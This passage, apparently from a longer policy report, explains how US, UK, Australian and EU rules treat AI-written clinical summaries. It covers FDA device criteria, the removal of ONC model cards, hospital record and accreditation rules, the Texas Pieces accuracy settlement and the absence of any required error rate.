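The third criterion allows software to list follow-up options after a hospital stay, so the lung patient's summary could include the line "Options: repeat scan in three months, PET scan, or referral to a lung specialist." If the software wrote only "Repeat scan in three months" when other choices were reasonable, it would probably fail the criterion by giving a specific directive.

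The list could still fail the fourth criterion. One FDA example is software that reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. It isn't for urgent decisions, its labeling states its purpose, and its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The FDA nevertheless considers it a device because the clinician cannot see which information the software took from the record, lacks details about the development and validation data, and isn't told which factors most influenced the recommendation. A summarizer that suggested scans for a lung nodule without showing the nodule's size, the guideline it applied, or whether the smoking history was missing would have much the same problem.

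A plan that a doctor wrote in the notes is different, because the summarizer is only reporting it. The case is less clear when the summarizer invents the plan, as GPT-4 did when it added specialist appointments to emergency summaries. Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what the developer intends it to do, so an occasional invented plan probably doesn't make a summarizer a device. That argument would be weaker for a developer that knew its product regularly invented plans.

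The third case is a summary used in an emergency. In the FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. One of the FDA's examples is software that uses a radiologist's reported findings and other patient information to indicate whether a suspected stroke patient should go to a major stroke center. That software is a device even though its input is only text. Software that writes a summary for the same decision would presumably be a device too.

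It is less clear whether the one-line summaries that emergency physicians use for all their patients count as time-sensitive work. On a strict reading they do, because the tool is sold to emergency departments. On a lenient reading, the task matters more than the setting, and summarizing the history of a patient with a sprained wrist is not urgent. The repeated use of the word "intended" favors the lenient reading. A general chart summarizer could then remain outside device regulation even if a doctor reads its output a minute before treating a stroke, with little time to check it.

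### What device status would change

A device usually has to meet FDA requirements before sale, such as clearance or approval, unless an exemption applies or the agency chooses not to enforce them. The developer also has duties after sale, including reporting certain harms. The decision support guidance sets no maximum rate of unsupported or altered statements, or of omissions, for any software.

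Whether a product counts as a medical device can also depend on who is meant to read its output. The FDA says software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the device definition, although it does not enforce the rules for some low-risk products. If a nurse edits a plain-language discharge summary before handing it over, the nurse is arguably the software's user. A patient portal that generates advice about when to return to hospital, with no clinician in between, is much more clearly software for patients.

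One product can also have both device and non-device functions. An assistant might summarize a chart, which is probably not a device function, and raise an alarm for sepsis, which the FDA says is. Congress also allowed the health secretary to bring excluded software back under regulation if it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary does this by issuing an order after a notice and comment period.

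### The end of federal model cards

A second federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs. Since January 2025, a rule called HTI-1 has required certified software that offers a predictive tool to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these cover who built and paid for the tool, its purpose and known limits, its training data, its validation and performance, and plans for maintaining and monitoring it. People often call this information a model card. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

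It is unclear whether HTI-1 covered AI summaries. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the definition, which requires a model that supports decisions, derives relationships from training data and produces a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis". An LLM derives relationships from training data, and doctors use summaries to make decisions, but it is less clear whether a summary is an analysis or just a shorter copy. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC health IT certification program* (2023) notes that the definition did not depend on the technology's risk or intended use, which favors a reading broad enough to include summaries. A summary that ranked a patient's problems or suggested follow-up would fit the definition more easily than one that only condensed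 notes.

This question will matter much less if ONC finalizes HTI-5, a deregulatory rule it proposed in December 2025. The rule would remove 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revise seven. One revision would delete the model card requirements. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory policy on AI.

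ONC issued the final rule in October 2026, and most of it takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office. ONC abandoned many of the proposed cuts and removed only 14 criteria, but it kept the plan to remove model cards. Nonalgorithmic reports that the rule also removes the duty to manage risks.

ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms fell under the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. In 2024 it had encouraged clinicians to ask for the information in model cards, and its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) suggested the words "show me the source attributes!"

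ONC is probably right about clinicians, since a doctor with ten minutes per patient has little reason to read about a model's training data. But a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital teams that buy tools and oversee their safety. Those teams could compare a vendor's stated performance with their own audit results.

Referring safety to the FDA also leaves a gap, because many decision support tools fall outside device regulation. The nondiscrimination rule could matter if a summarizer omitted women's symptoms more often than men's, but it doesn't address a tool that makes equally serious mistakes for everyone. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their contracts and ask for them again with every model update. A large hospital system may be able to insist on this, but a small hospital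 whose record supplier also provides the summarizer will have less bargaining power.

### Responsibility for a signed summary

Medicare's rules for hospitals include little about how a clinician writes a document. Federal regulation 42 CFR 482.24 does require records to be accurately written, and entries to be complete, dated, timed and authenticated by the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service. The record of a hospital stay must also include a discharge summary that covers the outcome, where the patient went and provisions for follow-up care.

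The rule applies whether a doctor typed the summary or an LLM drafted it. A signature makes a named clinician responsible, but the regulation does not require the clinician to compare every claim with its source. A hospital's policy can be more specific, for instance by requiring the signer to check the drug list and pending results. Chart summaries that never enter the record may fall outside the rule.

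The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, also holds physicians accountable for how they use AI. This is reasonable for errors a careful doctor could catch, but less so when the software omits a fact from an outside record the doctor had no reason to open. A doctor can therefore be responsible for an error the software caused, and a hospital needs to investigate its software even when the doctor who signed the summary should have noticed the mistake.

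In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It has seven elements:

- policies and governance
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- ongoing quality monitoring
- voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- education and training

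Quality monitoring is the most valuable addition for summaries because it gives hospitals a continuing task, which a clinician's signature does not. But the guidance is voluntary, covers all kinds of AI, and does not set an error rate or a sample size. A hospital could follow it with a careful monthly audit or just by reviewing users' complaints.

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a clinic or hospital uses generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for contacting a person. The notice isn't required if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message, so an AI-drafted discharge letter can reach the patient without a label after even a brief review by a doctor. The law doesn't cover chart summaries that only clinicians see.

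### Advertised error rates in Texas

The best-known enforcement case about AI summaries concerned advertising. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarized hospital patients' conditions and treatment for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy claims were probably false and could have misled hospitals. He announced a settlement in September 2024, and Pieces denied wrongdoing.

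Under the settlement, the company must either define any accuracy measure it advertises and explain the calculation, or have an independent auditor support the claim. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses and the limits of its products. The settlement imposed no fine and did not establish the software's true error rate.

A rate that low would be very hard to verify. If the unit is a whole summary, then to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. At the Salford graders' speed, this would take about 43,000 hours. A company could use an automated checker instead, but the claim would depend on the errors the checker missed.

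### NHS safety cases and device status

British authorities have been more willing to treat summarization as a medical function. In its April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, NHS England distinguishes plain transcription from further processing by generative AI, such as summarization, and says that a product that does such processing is likely to qualify as a medical device. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), looks at the purpose the manufacturer claims for a product, so a scribe's advertising, as well as its code, can affect whether it counts as a medical device.

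NHS England expects AI scribes that summarize to have at least Class I medical device status, the lowest-risk class. For most Class I devices, the manufacturer declares that the product meets the requirements and registers it with the MHRA, without an outside body assessing it first.

Two NHS standards add a more detailed process, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organizations that deploy it. Each manufacturer and organization must have a registered clinician as its clinical safety officer, and keep a log of hazards and a safety case explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. For a tool that writes discharge summaries, the manufacturer might list "paused blood thinner never restarted" as a hazard, estimate its severity and likelihood, and add a rule that displays every paused drug. The hospital would then assess how the tool works with its own records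 and staff.

The risk grid that Asgari and colleagues used has the same five levels of consequence as NHS guidance for these standards. Placing an error on such a grid requires an estimate of how often it occurs, which gives people a reason to measure. However, the process doesn't specify a method, so an estimate based on 25 mock consultations can be used in the same way as one based on thousands of real summaries. NHS England also expects clinicians to check a scribe's output before they approve it, and warns that organizations may still be liable for harm.

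### Australia and the European Union

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration does not treat an AI scribe as a medical device if the software only transcribes and summarizes what the clinician and patient said. If it analyzes the conversation and adds a diagnosis or treatment that the clinician did not state, it is likely to be a medical device, which the supplier must register before sale.

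This makes the dispute over inference a legal question. A scribe that turned stomach pain and ibuprofen use into an unstated diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease could trigger additional regulation in Australia, while one that reported only the symptoms and the doctor's plan would not. A developer that follows the Augnito group's proposal to let models infer diagnoses may therefore face more regulation. Australia's health practitioner regulator, Ahpra, expects practitioners to check the accuracy of notes from either kind of scribe.

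Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, whether software is a device also depends first on the manufacturer's intended purpose. Software that only stores or transmits records, or performs simple searches of them, is not a device. An LLM that condenses a chart does more than that, but its maker could still argue that it serves an administrative purpose. That argument is much weaker if the maker presents the summary as help with diagnosis or treatment.

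Under Rule 11 of the EU regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is normally at least Class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An independent organization called a notified body must assess devices in Class IIa and above. The manufacturer must also evaluate clinical evidence and keep collecting data after sale. The same summarizer could be outside device regulation in the United States, declared compliant by its own manufacturer in Britain, and subject to outside assessment in the EU.

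The EU's AI Act classes AI medical devices that need a notified body as high-risk and adds duties for them. The developer must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions. The system must allow effective human oversight, and the people overseeing it must be able to stay aware of automation bias. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2, 2028, and in December it proposed taking medical devices out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk requirements. The duties would not yet apply in December 2026 under either date.

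### Measured errors or a clinician's review

| Rule or guidance | Measured performance | Clinician's review |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, software outside the device definition | Recommends describing validation results | Must be possible |
| HTI-1, until December 28, 2026 | Developer discloses validation and performance of covered tools | Not required |
| Medicare record rule | Not required | Responsible person authenticates the entry |
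| Joint Commission and CHAI | Recommends monitoring | Left to hospital policy |
| California AB 3030 | Not required | Removes the need for an AI notice |
| NHS standards and scribe guidance | Likelihood of each hazard, measured or estimated | Expected before approval |
| Australia, scribe that is not a device | Not required | Practitioner checks the note |
| EU AI Act, high-risk devices | Developer declares accuracy and measures | System must allow human oversight |

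None of these sets a maximum error rate for summaries. The EU's AI Act would come closest to requiring a published error rate, but it leaves room to choose a measure that makes the rate look lower, such as the share of faulty sentences instead of the share of faulty summaries. A more useful rule would specify whether to count errors by sentence or by summary, what counts as a serious error and what kind of records to test, and would require separate reporting of omissions.

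Most of the other regimes rely on a clinician's review without requiring anyone to measure how many errors it catches. The Texas settlement doesn't fill this gap, because it applies only to one company and the figures that company chooses to advertise. If a vendor publishes no error rate, regulators have no false figure to challenge and hospitals have nothing to compare with their own audits.
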